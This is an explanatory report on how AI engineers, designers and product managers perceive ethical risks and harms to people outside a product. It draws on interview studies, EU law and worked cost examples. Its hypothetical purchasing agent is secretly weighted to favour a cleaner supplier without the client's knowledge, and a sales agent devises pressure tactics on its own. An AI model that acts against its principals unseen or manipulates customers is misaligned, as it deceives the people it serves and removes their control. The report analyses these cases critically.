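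The technical participants who relied on company policy give some support to the claim that engineers follow rules. But wanting a human to take the final decision, as Participant 8 did, is rule-based reasoning only if the reason is that policy demands it. Participant 7, a product manager, sounds most like a rule-follower, emphasising bias, compliance and best practice in communication. Participant 6, who works on the technical side and so counts here as an engineer, reasoned from fairness.

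Participant 9, the only designer, returned to core principles even after acknowledging practical concerns. This fits the Swedish claim that designers see a system's wider effects, but not the claim that they start from users, because principles about justice or sustainability differ from users' needs as a starting point. The designer's label, ethics-centric, applies to three of the nine people in the table, so someone picked from it at random would have a one in three chance of having the same label.

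### Blaming the person who uses the tool

Participant 4, a software engineer, said "You can't put any type of responsibility on the tool", a view that neither half of the Swedish claim predicts. The engineer argued that people decide how to use it, and asked whether it would be OneNote's fault if someone used the note-taking program to plan a robbery.

The comparison works best when the user chooses the harmful act. A robber who types a plan into OneNote knows what the plan is, but the sales agent's owner asked only for more sales, and the agent arrived at the pressure tactics by itself. If the maker adds a control for aggressiveness and explains what it does, an owner who turns it up takes on much more of the responsibility, although the maker has still decided how far the control will go. In the purchasing dilemma, the client can hardly be responsible for a setting that nobody mentioned.

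Other technical workers have shifted responsibility in a similar way. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) describes developers who took steps to prevent harm, then considered it the user's job to stay safe. They usually thought about responsibility in terms of money, customer relations or the law. One of them, who worked on healthcare AI, felt more personally responsible because the system directly affected some users' well-being. This suggests that the product people work on may affect their sense of responsibility as much as their profession does.

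For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who were building AI agents. One called an agent "just a tool for the office worker" and thought the worker was to blame if it worked badly. Another disagreed, saying nobody should lose a job over an agent's mistake. Fifteen described their responsibility as limited for risks that came from other teams' components or lay outside what they saw as their role. One of them said, "I'm the tech guy", and did not really see regulation as their concern, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that engineers start from rules.

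The IBM developers generally dealt with risks to the product and the business before wider ones such as job losses. Eleven of the 35 used regulation to judge how serious a risk was, but mainly because breaking the rules could lead to fines or lawsuits. The developers had all already worked on reducing an agent's risks, so they were probably more alert to them than most developers. Because they all came from IBM, the company's culture may explain some of their answers.

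### Choosing between two suppliers

The purchasing dilemma deals most directly with external effects, because the suppliers' emissions harm people outside the deal. Roberts and Zarrin give no figures, so the ones below are invented for illustration. A client needs parts and can choose between two suppliers. Assume that each tonne of emissions does €100 of damage to other people.

| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
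|---|---|---|
| Price the client pays | €100,000 | €103,000 |
| Emissions | 50 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| Damage to others | €5,000 | €1,000 |
| Full cost | €105,000 | €104,000 |

B is €1,000 cheaper once the damage from emissions is included, because the client pays €3,000 more and everyone else avoids a total of €4,000 of harm. The extra €3,000 cuts emissions by 40 tonnes, so B remains cheaper as long as each tonne does more than €75 of damage.

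Real estimates of the damage vary widely. *Damage to the ocean nearly doubles economic cost of climate change* (Jacobo, 2026) reports an estimate of $97.20 per ton of carbon dioxide, of which $46.20 is harm to the oceans. The total is above €75 at January 2026 exchange rates, but without the oceans it drops to $51, which favors A.

The German environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, uses much higher values. Its *UBA-Empfehlung zu den Klimakosten* (2026) puts the damage from a tonne emitted in 2026 at €350 if the welfare of people alive today counts for more than that of future generations, and at €1,000 if both count equally. At €350, B's advantage grows to €11,000. The agency's *Greenhouse Gas Emissions* explains that the figures are high partly because it values damage in poorer countries as though it had happened to people with German incomes. The agency also warns that its model leaves out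 many effects, including extreme weather and tipping points. The agent should pick B with either German value, but a company that adopts one has made a moral choice about future people and poorer countries. A client who sees only a list of suppliers would not notice that choice.

Buying from either supplier is lawful, so asking "is it legal?" gives the agent no reason to choose B. The law would favour B only if it limited the emissions or made the supplier pay for them. If both suppliers already paid €70 a tonne, their prices would include most of the damage, and the agent should add only the remaining €30, because adding the whole €100 would count most of the damage twice. A would then cost €101,500 in full and B €103,300, so A would be the better choice.

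Asking "what does the customer want?" leads to A, unless the client has an emissions target or cares about the climate for other reasons. The client saves €3,000 by choosing A, while the extra €4,000 of damage falls on people outside the conversation. Interviewing the client more carefully, or interviewing the staff who use the agent, would not bring those people in.

Both questions are still worth asking. A lawyer would ask whether the contract lets the maker change how the agent chooses suppliers without telling the client. Even if the contract allows this, asking what the client wants would reveal that the client thinks the agent is broken and wants an explanation. Roberts's supervisor character overlooks this when saying the agent is working as intended. The client would also mention the delays, which the table leaves out. If late deliveries from B cost the client another €1,500, B's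 full cost rises to €105,500 and A becomes the better choice.

A design-centric participant might respond by showing the client the emissions measure and adding a switch to turn it off. The measure would no longer be secret, but this leaves the choice of supplier to the client, who saves €3,000 on this order by turning it off. Keeping it on by default will mostly affect clients who never look at the settings or don't mind paying more. If the measure is compulsory, the agent will choose supplier B every time, at least until clients move to a competitor whose agent ignores emissions.

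An ethics-centric participant is the most likely to ask about people outside the deal, but still has to compare full costs. Someone who always prefers the cleaner supplier on principle would choose B even at €110,000. B's full cost would then be €111,000 against €105,000 for A, and the client could do more good by buying from A and spending the difference on cheaper ways to cut emissions. Concern for the climate also doesn't entitle the maker to spend the client's money without telling them.

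### Should teams mix kinds of reasoning?

Roberts and Zarrin found that most participants relied on one or two kinds of reasoning and rarely combined all three. They recommend that companies building agents find out which kinds their teams use, change who is on a team or how it runs meetings if one kind is missing, and train people to use several.

Their study cannot show that this would lead to better decisions, because they interviewed individuals, did not watch teams at work and had no independent way of judging which answers were right. The idea that each kind of reasoning contributes something valuable is their own assessment. The supplier example makes it plausible, since someone thinking about the client's confusion, the need for a visible setting or the damage to outsiders could easily miss the other two.

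A mixed team might still choose badly. Suppose one member of each kind votes on whether the emissions measure should be compulsory. The customer-centric member votes no because the client wants low prices, and the design-centric member votes no because the client should be able to turn the measure on or off. The ethics-centric member is outvoted two to one, and clients who care mostly about price keep buying from A. Hearing about the harm to outsiders is an improvement, but the team also needs a way to give that harm weight when none of its members bear it.

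Choosing team members with different job titles would be an unreliable way to get different kinds of reasoning, since the three product managers in the table disagreed with one another. A simpler approach might be to have every team answer the same questions: who pays for this decision, who is harmed without having a say, what the client knows, and what the law requires. Engineers and designers can both do the arithmetic involved, such as multiplying 40 tonnes by €100. But people often fill in such lists mechanically, and a colleague who cares about the answer may be harder to ignore.

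Some evidence comes from people who work in mixed teams. De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, gathered the views of 25 professionals, including five designers, on four AI projects at a software company operating in Brazil and Portugal. Participants thought diverse teams were better at spotting bias. One said a deaf colleague's presence made the team reconsider how people would interact with the system.

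These are opinions about what helped, and the researchers did not count the biases that different teams found. People who know that a study is about the value of diversity may also be reluctant to say it made no difference. Much of the diversity was of another kind, such as gender, disability and personal experience. A deaf colleague can tell the team things about using a product that hearing colleagues don't know, whatever kind of moral argument they each prefer. For the scheduling agent, a parent who has had to turn down evening shifts might be more useful than another person who reasons from principles.

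The company's incentives may matter more than who is on the team. Lee and colleagues suggest helping developers imagine the people an agent affects, but add that this works only if managers give reducing risks the same importance as commercial goals. An ethics-centric colleague who wants the purchasing agent to choose B is asking the company to sell a product that costs its clients €3,000 more on an order. If the team's bonuses depend on keeping those clients, she will probably lose the argument even if everyone agrees with her figures.

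## What engineers who work by rules notice and leave out

Engineers often recognise the ethical risks of the AI systems they build but lack the power to act on them, according to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026). The announcement is based on interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers readily named problems such as inaccurate outputs, unfair automated decisions and systems that are hard to explain. Many also described safeguards they wanted but felt unable to put in place.

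The researchers presented the study at a conference as *Who Governs the Builders?*, having posted a version under another title in August. Vlasceanu and Collins (2026), in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build an explanation out of the interviews instead of testing one they already had. They concluded that every participant had "ethical awareness without ethical agency", whatever their experience, employer or technical speciality. They blame five features of the workplace:

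- Many engineers work on parts of the system that are far removed from its users.
- Companies hand ethics over to tools and checkboxes.
- Leaders reward speed over rigour.
- Commercial pressure wears down engineers' motivation over time.
- Employers ask engineers for ethical judgements that they have no training to make.

One participant thought that all the concerns were valid and that "none of them get raised". The university calls the result "compliance theatre", where organisations signal a commitment to ethics but don't consistently act on it. The scheduling agent in Roberts's dilemma passed every required review while favouring workers without children. Those reviews would be compliance theatre if the engineers knew about the pattern and the reviewers checked only that the forms were complete.

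An engineer who brings up only the harms listed in a regulation may have missed the others, or she may have learned that raising them is bad for her career. Her colleagues would see the same behaviour either way, so they can't tell from it whether she noticed the other harms. If she missed them, a designer might point them out. But if she is keeping quiet, she needs a manager who will listen, because a designer hired to help may end up keeping quiet too.

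The study can't show which explanation is more common. The university's announcement does not give the number of interviewees, so "every participant" could mean eight people or fifty. People who agree to talk about ethics probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and blaming an employer is more comfortable than admitting they never thought about a problem. The study also has no comparison group of designers, who might feel just as powerless. The researchers plan a larger survey of engineers.

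Published frameworks also list the risks the engineers named. Accuracy, fairness and explainability appear in most sets of AI principles, and the announcement mentions no engineer who worried about electricity use, congestion or jobs lost to automation. These engineers may notice more risks than their employers let them act on, but they still notice mostly those the frameworks cover. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues make a related criticism of other researchers, who ask software engineers about a particular principle such as fairness and so hear only about concerns specified in advance.

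Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the Manchester study, says that training individual engineers harder will not make a difference, although missing training is one of the five causes. Goldenkoff and Cech's *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?* describes a survey of more than 500 engineers, most of whom may not have worked on AI. Those with formal training in ethics and public welfare were 30% more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work, and 52% more likely to have taken action. If people can act only on issues they notice, trained engineers who noticed an issue were about 17% more likely to act than untrained engineers who noticed one (1.52 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 1.17), and most of the overall difference in action came from noticing more. Engineers who already cared about ethics may have chosen courses that covered it, so the training may not explain the difference. Even so,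 the figures are hard to reconcile with the view that engineers already know enough.

### How a rule directs attention

Rules can narrow what a team works on even when everyone in it is conscientious. With the self-driving taxis, it might happen like this:

1. A rule names a harm. Vehicle approval law requires the car to avoid hitting people.
2. The company assigns the harm to someone. A safety engineer gets the job, a budget and a deadline.
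3. That person files evidence. The engineer runs the tests and sends the results to the approval authority.
4. Harms without a rule have no owner. A test driver notices that empty taxis outside the station hold up the buses, but nobody has a budget for buses or a form on which to report them.

The safety engineer may care about the bus passengers and mention them at the next meeting, and her colleagues may agree with her. But they have to finish the collision report by Friday, and nobody will ask them afterward what they did about the buses.

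Even when a rule covers a harm, the report can understate it. If the rule counted only crashes that set off an airbag, as Tesla's own statistics did, an engineer could report no crashes for a car that sometimes knocks people down without setting off the airbag.

Rules also take up time. Suppose a team has 100 hours for safety and ethics before a release, and the required tests take 80. The other 20 can go to problems that no rule mentions. If a new reporting duty takes 15 of those hours, five are left. The duty may still be worthwhile, but it leaves the bus passengers worse off unless the company adds hours.

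For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, researchers at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland interviewed six people in 2019 at five companies that developed AI. All six thought ethics was useful, but they answered "no" when asked whether their development practices took it into account. Only the development lead at a small healthcare company saw ethics as a practical matter for the current product, and this person said the team thought about ethics "even less because we already have such clear regulations and requirements".

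The researchers conclude that regulation forces developers to deal with ethical issues and makes developers more aware of them. The healthcare developer's remark supports the first claim better than the second. Regulation may have led the team to spend more time on patient data and less on anything the rules left out, though we can't tell what the team missed, if anything.

The researchers also recorded what prompted each person's concerns. Legislation or regulation was a factor for only two of the six, the healthcare developer and a development lead at a vehicle company. The others were responding to the needs of their company, project or customers. So an engineer's respect for rules may come from working in a heavily regulated industry. The Swedish engineer who wanted self-driving cars certified was also talking about vehicles.

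Most of the Finnish study's interviewees thought of harm as physical harm to people, and they often ignored effects that appear only when many systems are in use. The researchers give the example of human drivers who become cautious or erratic around self-driving cars, which then confuses the cars. Even the interviewee with "designer" in their job title admitted to not having really spoken to the end users.

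Some engineers defer to rules without knowing what they are. For *Engineering Privacy by Design*, Bednar, Spiekermann and Langheinrich (2019) interviewed four senior engineers and two heads of academic software groups. Five of the six regarded privacy as a legal issue that somebody had to settle before engineers could work on it. One said, "Without a legal framework there is no chance of getting privacy," although the EU had had a data protection directive since 1995. Some of the interviewees also found lawyers tiresome to work with, which probably made it harder for them to learn what the law already required.

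Bednar and colleagues cite an earlier study that surveyed 1,076 IT professionals in Hungary and the Netherlands. Most respondents thought they were not responsible for ensuring that the system they worked on was legal, and left that to managers or clients. They expected someone else to look up the rules, so they were not taking even the rule-based approach.

Companies seem to be hiring more people to work by rules. In *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, Donig tracks company jobs meant to make technology serve human values. Ethics roles, such as AI ethicist and algorithmic auditor, fell from 58% of these jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical compliance roles came to dominate. A share can fall because other jobs multiply, so the figures don't show how many ethicists lost their jobs. But someone newly hired to work on responsible AI is now more likely to work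 from legal requirements.

Commercial pressure only partly explains what people overlook. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people from law enforcement, companies, research and survivor support who were involved with AI systems for fighting human trafficking. All of them wanted to stop exploitation, but Do-Ngoc and Carmel conclude that their professions and institutions still influenced which problems they recognised as ethical and which they acted on. A compliance perspective treats trafficking as a liability that a company has to manage, while a humanitarian one treats it as a harm from which people need protection.

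The difference matters to people who never use the software. Some software searches escort advertisements for signs of trafficking, but the same signs appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. A compliance team could document its search thoroughly without asking what happens to a sex worker whom the software flags by mistake. Do-Ngoc and Carmel chose their interviewees for variety and do not treat them as representative of their professions. Still, their account is stronger evidence than the Manchester study that background shapes perception, because the people they describe differed in what they noticed as well as in what they could do about it.

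### Creators of human-like AI

The Manchester engineers were aware of well-known risks, but awareness seems much less consistent when researchers ask about people who are seldom mentioned in discussions of AI. In *I Hadn't Thought About That*, Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025) used two interviews and two surveys per participant to study 16 researchers, designers and engineers in the United States who worked on robots, chatbots and other human-like AI. Twelve had not considered the accessibility needs of neurodivergent people, such as those with autism or ADHD.

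Several participants had thought about other disabilities. One provided a screen reader for blind people and another made a chatbot accessible to colour-blind users, but neither knew what a neurodivergent person would need. Rules may partly explain this, since established accessibility standards are quite specific about screen readers and colours but much vaguer about how a chatbot should talk to someone with autism. Rizvi and colleagues do not report whether the participants were following a standard, so this is only a guess.

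The participants also guessed at what neurodivergent users need. One left out humour in case these users misread it, while others assumed that they lack motivation and need extra encouragement. None of those who made the assumption about motivation had studied these users' needs.

A user-centred approach ought to include neurodivergent people who talk to a chatbot, but human-like AI could also affect autistic people who never use it. Some participants described text-only or monotonous communication as "robotic" and designed their products to seem warmer and more expressive. Many autistic people prefer text, and autistic people are already compared to robots. Rizvi and colleagues worry that these products will reinforce the idea that only one style of communication is properly human. Most participants did not discuss possible external effects like this one. Rizvi and colleagues' argument relies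 on earlier research about dehumanisation, though, and the study did not measure whether chatbots change anyone's opinion of autistic people.

Professional background seemed to matter somewhat. Three participants whom Rizvi and colleagues describe as focused on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, raised the problem of biased models, while the AI-focused participants did not. Asked about accessibility, one technical participant said, "We weren't UI people; we were ML people," meaning the team worked on machine learning, not the user interface. Another thought accessibility was the product team's job. As in the fourth step of the taxi example, each person can name somebody else who should be responsible for the problem.

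The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the study's participant list gives AI as the field of one of those three people. People outside AI also overlooked neurodivergent users. Of the 16 participants, seven worked in AI and nine in human-computer or human-robot interaction, so at least five of the 12 who had not considered these users came from fields that are supposed to study people. When asked what stood in the way of accessibility, participants most often mentioned their organisation's priorities, as the Manchester engineers might have.

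### What EU law requires

How much an engineer leaves out by following rules depends on what the rules cover. The EU has more rules on AI than most jurisdictions, so it is a good place to test this.

Very little of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies directly to the driving software in a self-driving car. The Act leaves products such as cars, aircraft and trains largely to older laws, and mainly requires the European Commission to consider the Act's requirements for high-risk AI when writing new rules for these products. An engineer who builds the taxi's driving system therefore has to consult vehicle approval law, including a 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles.

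That regulation contains one of the clearest rules protecting non-users. If a crash will endanger someone's life whatever the car does, the system must not weigh people by their personal characteristics or put the lives of people inside the car ahead of those outside it. An engineer who follows this rule will protect pedestrians even without any special sympathy for them, while a designer who asked only passengers what they wanted might well hear that the car should save passengers first.

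Other people affected by AI get less protection, as these examples show.

| Who is affected | What EU law requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians in the car's path | The carmaker must satisfy an approval authority that the car drives safely | Whether people feel safe walking near the cars |
| Passers-by filmed by the car's cameras | The company must assess serious privacy risks | Whether anyone asks the passers-by |
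| People applying for a loan | Under the AI Act, a bank must assess how a credit-scoring system affects their rights | Whether the bank changes its plans as a result |
| People harmed by emissions | Makers of general-purpose AI models must document energy use, and large data centres must report theirs | How much energy they may use |
| Motorists stuck behind empty taxis | No specific duty on the carmaker | National and local governments can set limits |
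| Taxi drivers who lose their work | No duty on the carmaker towards other companies' drivers | Almost everything |

The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires the privacy assessment for large-scale monitoring of public places, so a company with a fleet of camera-equipped taxis would probably have to do one. The company must also seek the views of the people it films, but only "where appropriate". This rule is meant for people like the passers-by Friedman and colleagues studied on the plaza with the fountain.

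The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment comes closer to a general duty to look for indirect stakeholders. An organisation must describe which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. The duty applies to public bodies and private providers of public services that use certain high-risk systems, and to companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Because the organisation using the system is responsible for the assessment, the engineers who built the system may never see it. A separate part of the Act requires them to look for risks to health, safety and rights.

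Roberts's scheduling agent would count as high-risk under the Act, because it allocates work according to how individuals behave and influences who gets promoted. Its maker would have to check for discrimination against parents. An ordinary private employer would have to tell its staff about the agent but would not have to assess how it affects their rights. The purchasing agent is not in any high-risk category, so the Act gives its maker no reason to ask about suppliers' emissions.

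The Act set these high-risk duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. If the delay applies, a bank that installs a credit-scoring system in late 2026 can lawfully skip the rights assessment for now. A manager who goes strictly by the rules will skip it, although applicants face the same errors in either year. Discrimination and data protection law still apply.

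Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, have had to document how much energy each model is known or estimated to consume, with an exemption for some open-source models. Regulators can request the figures. A separate directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use. Neither law limits how much energy a company can use. An engineer who works by these rules will notice the electricity because she has to record it, but the rules give her no reason to use less.

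She may have other reasons. European power stations already pay for their carbon emissions, so the price of electricity covers part of the damage, as in the example where both suppliers paid for some of their emissions. A price affects even people who would never read or care about a rights assessment.

A bank could easily complete its rights assessment just for show, describing the affected groups accurately and then using the system exactly as planned. Carmakers would find that harder, because an approval authority can test the car on a track. The University of Manchester similarly urges regulators to check whether companies follow their safeguards in practice, not only whether they have the right documents. Its complaint is about weak rules and weak checks, and an engineer could agree with all of it and still want more regulation.

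### Rules as a ground for refusing

*The ethical wisdom of AI developers* (Griffin, Green and Welie, 2024) draws on interviews held in 2022 with 40 developers around the world. Twenty-seven had been unsure of the right thing to do with a dataset or model at some point in the previous five years. The researchers asked these 27 where they had gone for help, and asked the ten who had never been unsure where they would go. Fifteen mentioned trusted colleagues, 11 managers, and nine said there was nowhere to go. One would have asked the community that the system affected. Nobody would have consulted a code of ethics, although nearly 100 codes for AI existed.

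These answers do not fit the claim that engineers settle ethical questions by consulting published frameworks. Some of the managers may have passed on company policy, which would be a kind of rule. Published guidance can also change. One developer recalled that it once advised against collecting data on race unless the product needed it, but now encouraged companies to make sure their products perform equally well for different groups, which is hard to check without such data.

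In the same interviews, 17 of the 37 developers who answered the question said they could pause a project or withdraw part of a system while someone investigated a possible harm. Another 13 could take the problem to a manager, and seven had no authority to step in. Even developers who have this power in principle may find it harder to use a week before a launch. But the answers suggest that the Manchester findings do not hold everywhere, or that engineers' confidence depends on how an interviewer words the question.

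When an engineer lacks that authority, a rule can supply some of it. An engineer whom Bednar and colleagues interviewed mentioned requests he disagreed with ethically, such as checking users' location or age for market research, and said, "then we have to do it". His manager can simply disagree if he says the feature is wrong, but has to consult a lawyer or take a risk if he says it is illegal. Another interviewee said, "the more liability your corporation has, the more careful it is."

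In a survey of 124 engineers that accompanied these interviews, 63% felt responsible for building in privacy, but 52% said they did not have the autonomy to do it, and only 22% thought time would not be a problem. Goodwill may therefore not be enough. A legal duty forces a company to schedule the work, even if nobody on the team cares much about the people it protects. The respondents came from the mailing list of one technology conference and many worked in research, so the percentages may differ elsewhere. Bednar and colleagues also count interaction designers as engineers, so the survey can't show that the problem is specific to one profession.

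Citing a rule may also be safer for an engineer than raising an objection of her own, because pointing out a missing test is part of her job. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* that people in technology companies take a great personal risk when they raise ethics issues, especially if they come from marginalised backgrounds.

Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, would go further and require engineers to hold a licence before they can build commercial AI products. The profession would write its own technical and ethical standards and police its members. Sharma argues that this would move control over design from companies to engineers. In principle, an engineer could refuse to release the scheduling agent because she would lose her licence if she did, and anyone the company replaced her with would face the same risk. The profession might also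 give developers a source of outside scrutiny. *Excuses, excuses*, an article on the professional identity of AI developers, reports that they feel responsible for more than their job description but have no strong community they can ask to scrutinise their choices.

A licence would not make engineers more imaginative. Unless the standards required them to consider people who don't use the product, licensed engineers would document their work better but overlook the same harms as before. If engineers wrote the standards, they might also favour their own interests.

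Individuals seldom stop much without such backing. In the survey of 1,076 IT professionals, most said they would voice their disagreement but carry out the decision anyway. Brookings' *Researchers united* argues that perhaps no single employee can stop the release of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that people who resign in protest are replaceable. The article suggests that AI builders organise, as workers at Amazon and Google have sometimes done.

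Rules help less in a company that ignores them. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy EY in which 47% of AI decision-makers knew that their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster. A single lapse would be enough for a "yes", and EY sells advice on governance. In Inside Track x Big Tech's *Where is the Law?* (2026), people who describe themselves as senior British staff at the biggest technology companies accuse their own firms of "performative compliance" and of treating the law as an obstacle to growth. Their claims are hard to check because they are anonymous, but anonymity is also to be expected if speaking up is as risky as Ali and colleagues found.

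Even a well-enforced rule gives an engineer grounds to refuse work only if it names the harm involved. A robotics developer in the 2022 interviews worried that the research might eventually cost members of their own community their jobs. The developer noticed this without being prompted by a regulation. But no rule covered it, workplace incentives rewarded personal productivity, and the developer did not ask anyone for help.

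## What designers who start from users notice and leave out

Designers who work on AI worry about what people will believe a system can do, as Wang, Madaio and colleagues found in *Designing Responsible AI* (2023). One UX researcher asked people how they thought a new tool worked, and some said a person was looking at what they sent and replying very quickly. A test of the model's accuracy would miss this mistake, because the replies could all be correct. But someone who thinks a person is replying may trust the answers too much, or reveal things they would not tell a company's software.

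Wang and colleagues interviewed 15 UX practitioners, whom this report counts as designers, and eight specialists in responsible AI. All the interviewees and all six authors worked for the same large technology company. The lead author, from Georgia Tech, was an intern at Google Research. The interviews took place in June and July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, when designing with language models was still new.

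The designers adapted their usual methods to AI. When testers expected too much of one chatbot, the team made it look like an old-fashioned text terminal instead of a finished product. To find out what a model would do, designers typed in one instruction after another and read the replies, a practice they called "test-driving". Seven of them did this in their daily work with a company tool that required little knowledge of machine learning. The method was unreliable, and one designer had seen a space at the end of an instruction change the whole reply. Another worried that designers would write their own beliefs into the instructions, so he collected examples from other people.

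User tests needed new precautions too, because a model's output might offend the person trying it. Teams filtered the output and warned testers beforehand. In one project, designers had two and a half days to get a prototype to outside testers, and all they could do about offensive output was blank the screen and hope nobody had seen it. Another designer's team tried to match the interviewer's race or ethnicity to the participant's, so that people would feel able to talk about unfairness.

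The study can't show that engineers would have missed these problems, because Wang and colleagues compared the designers with the responsible AI specialists and had no group of engineers. The designers and the specialists named similar harms, including toxic output, stereotyping, misinformation, loss of privacy and too much reliance on AI. The designers looked for harms by picturing an ordinary person using the product, while teams invited the specialists specifically to find trouble. One specialist said, "I'm here to think about the worst of the worst."

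Misinformation and stereotyping can hurt people who never use a product, so these designers looked beyond their users to some extent. The list of harms includes neither job losses nor energy use, though the researchers don't present it as complete. The researchers looked for designers who were already dealing with responsible AI, and the ones they found had worked in UX for almost 12 years on average, so other designers probably notice less.

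Designers who noticed a problem still had to persuade a team that they had often joined late, and they had less power than some of the specialists, who could block a release. One designer, whose team was slow to respond to warnings, made fake newspaper headlines about how the product could go wrong, and the team backed off the idea. Fake headlines are an easy way to get a team thinking about the public, since newspapers write about people harmed by a product whether or not they are customers. They work only for harms that would make the news, which leaves out small ones such as a bus running two minutes late.

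### How often designers consider harm

The engineers in the Manchester study felt unable to act on the risks they saw, and designers seem to have similar trouble. In *What 96 Designers Taught Us About Harm*, Namer and Joines (2025) surveyed American UX and product designers in May and June 2023. The designers had at least three years' experience and worked in-house on products for customers. The survey was about digital products in general, so many of them may not have used AI.

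Fifty of the 96 said their teams never or only occasionally discussed ethics and harm, and four said their teams did so daily. Percentages elsewhere in the article imply that only 22 said their teams did so at least monthly. The other 24 presumably did not answer. If so, 69% of those who answered said their teams discussed ethics and harm occasionally at most.

Namer and Joines asked designers what stopped them from considering harm. Sixty-five chose conflicting goals or priorities, 61 chose lack of time or resources, and 57 chose lack of knowledge or training. Resistance from stakeholders (52) and company or team culture (42) came last. One designer wrote that "timelines don't account for time spent to consider harm". The Manchester engineers also blamed commercial pressure, haste and lack of training, so these obstacles don't seem specific to either profession.

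Thirty-nine of the designers felt confident that they could identify potential harm. Their confidence is hard to interpret, because extreme confidence was most common among the designers with the least experience.

The survey barely covers external effects. Namer and Joines took their definition of harm from a US standards agency, which limits it to adverse effects "experienced by an individual". They asked designers to choose the most important kind of harm from a list of physical, emotional, financial, privacy and societal harm, and gave fake news and propaganda as examples of societal harm. Privacy came first, with 35 votes. A designer worried about congestion or emissions would have had to interpret one of these categories broadly or write in another. Designers who see no value in the subject probably ignored the invitation to take part, so the typical team may discuss harm even less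 than the survey's figures suggest.

### Who gets into a user study

A designer's findings depend on whom she talks to. Suppose the self-driving taxi company asks a designer what its cars should do between rides. She recruits 12 people who often take taxis, and they tell her they want shorter waits. She then shows them an app in which a car arrives in four minutes instead of nine. They all give it top marks, and the company sends its empty cars to circle in the busiest streets.

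The designer did her job competently, but she chose participants because they might ride in the taxis, so she had no reason to invite a taxi driver who might lose work. One participant may drive to work every morning and hate the traffic, but the designer asked only about being a passenger. The ratings at the end covered the wait and the app, but not how the taxis affected anyone else.

User satisfaction can even be a warning sign. In *UX Matters*, Liao, Vorvoreanu and colleagues imagine a hospital where an AI system recommends treatments, a case they say is inspired by true events. Some clinicians resist the system because it adds to their workload. Others are so impressed that they accept its recommendations even when it is wrong, which harms patients, especially women, for whom the system tends to perform worse. The clinicians are the users, and the patients are indirect stakeholders.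 The clinicians who do the most harm with the system would probably rate it highest in a satisfaction survey. A designer who watched them work might still catch the problem, since overreliance on AI was one of the harms that Wang and colleagues' designers looked for.

Some effects don't exist yet when a designer runs her test. The invented figures below compare an hour of a small taxi trial with an hour of the full service.

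| | Trial with 5 taxis | Service with 500 taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 10 | 1,000 |
| Waiting time saved by each passenger | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Total time saved | 50 minutes | 5,000 minutes |
| Other motorists on the same roads | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Delay to each motorist | None | 30 seconds |
| Total delay | None | 10,000 minutes |

The five cars in the trial slow nobody down while the roads have room, but the 500 in the full service cause queues. Each ride then saves the passenger five minutes and delays other people by a total of ten. Passengers are as pleased with the full service as with the trial. Interviewing other motorists during the trial would not have helped, because they had nothing to complain about yet. Once the full service is running, each of them loses half a minute and probably blames the traffic lights. Someone has to calculate the total delay in advance,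 and a traffic engineer may be more likely to think of doing that than a UX researcher.

Recruiting a wider range of users doesn't solve this. The designers in Wang and colleagues' study tried to find testers of different ages, races and levels of technical skill, which can show that a product fails some of the people who use it. For the taxis, the testers would be more varied, but they would still all be passengers. One designer wanted to go further and said teams should "think about the greater good" in user tests, not only about buttons and font sizes.

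### Users, customers and clients

*Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* drew on interviews with 21 UX designers, AI engineers, data scientists and product managers at 14 organisations, and found that work on AI products rarely began with users' needs. One reason was that designers struggled to define in advance what an AI product would be like to use.

*Identifying the Barriers to Human-Centered Design in the Workplace* (Gorichanaz, 2025) analyses the experiences of 14 American UX professionals and identifies five situations that keep companies from designing around people's needs, including "Moving Fast and Breaking Things" and "Sidestepping Responsibility". Gorichanaz also reviews critics who object to human-centred design even when companies do it properly. They argue that it serves people's short-term desires because it creates products for a market, and that it ignores other species and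 the planet. If they are right, giving the taxi designer more time and authority would mostly produce shorter waits.

A company that says it listens to users may mean the people who pay, such as the employer who buys Roberts and Zarrin's scheduling agent. The difference between those who pay and those who use the product is easier to see in design consultancies, because the client is a separate company. Dindler, Krogh and colleagues (2022), in *Engagements and Articulations of Ethics in Design Practice*, interviewed 11 people who worked in Danish consultancies that design digital products. One said that clients sometimes wanted one thing and users another, which led to discussions about "who to please" and how to persuade the client. Another said that a designer who disliked a client's aim could not spoil the job, and that the alternative, becoming an activist, would probably have "some personal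 consequences".

These designers thought most about wider effects before a project began. Their firms turned down certain industries, usually tobacco and weapons, and one designer did not want to "bring more cigarettes into the world". The designers hesitated over working for a betting company because they might get people addicted, but they also wanted to make betting more social and enjoyable. Once a project was under way, the ethical questions narrowed to details of the product.

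This order of events could explain why the same designer may seem far-sighted in one conversation and narrow in the next. When deciding whether to work for a betting company, she can think about gamblers' families. After she signs the contract, she interviews gamblers about what they enjoy, and they are unlikely to bring up their families.

Dindler and colleagues told the interviewees what the study was about and asked them to bring examples where ethics was prominent, so everyday projects may involve less discussion of ethics. Danish workplaces also tend to have flat hierarchies. One consultancy took a vegetarian off a project he or she objected to, and designers elsewhere may not have that option.

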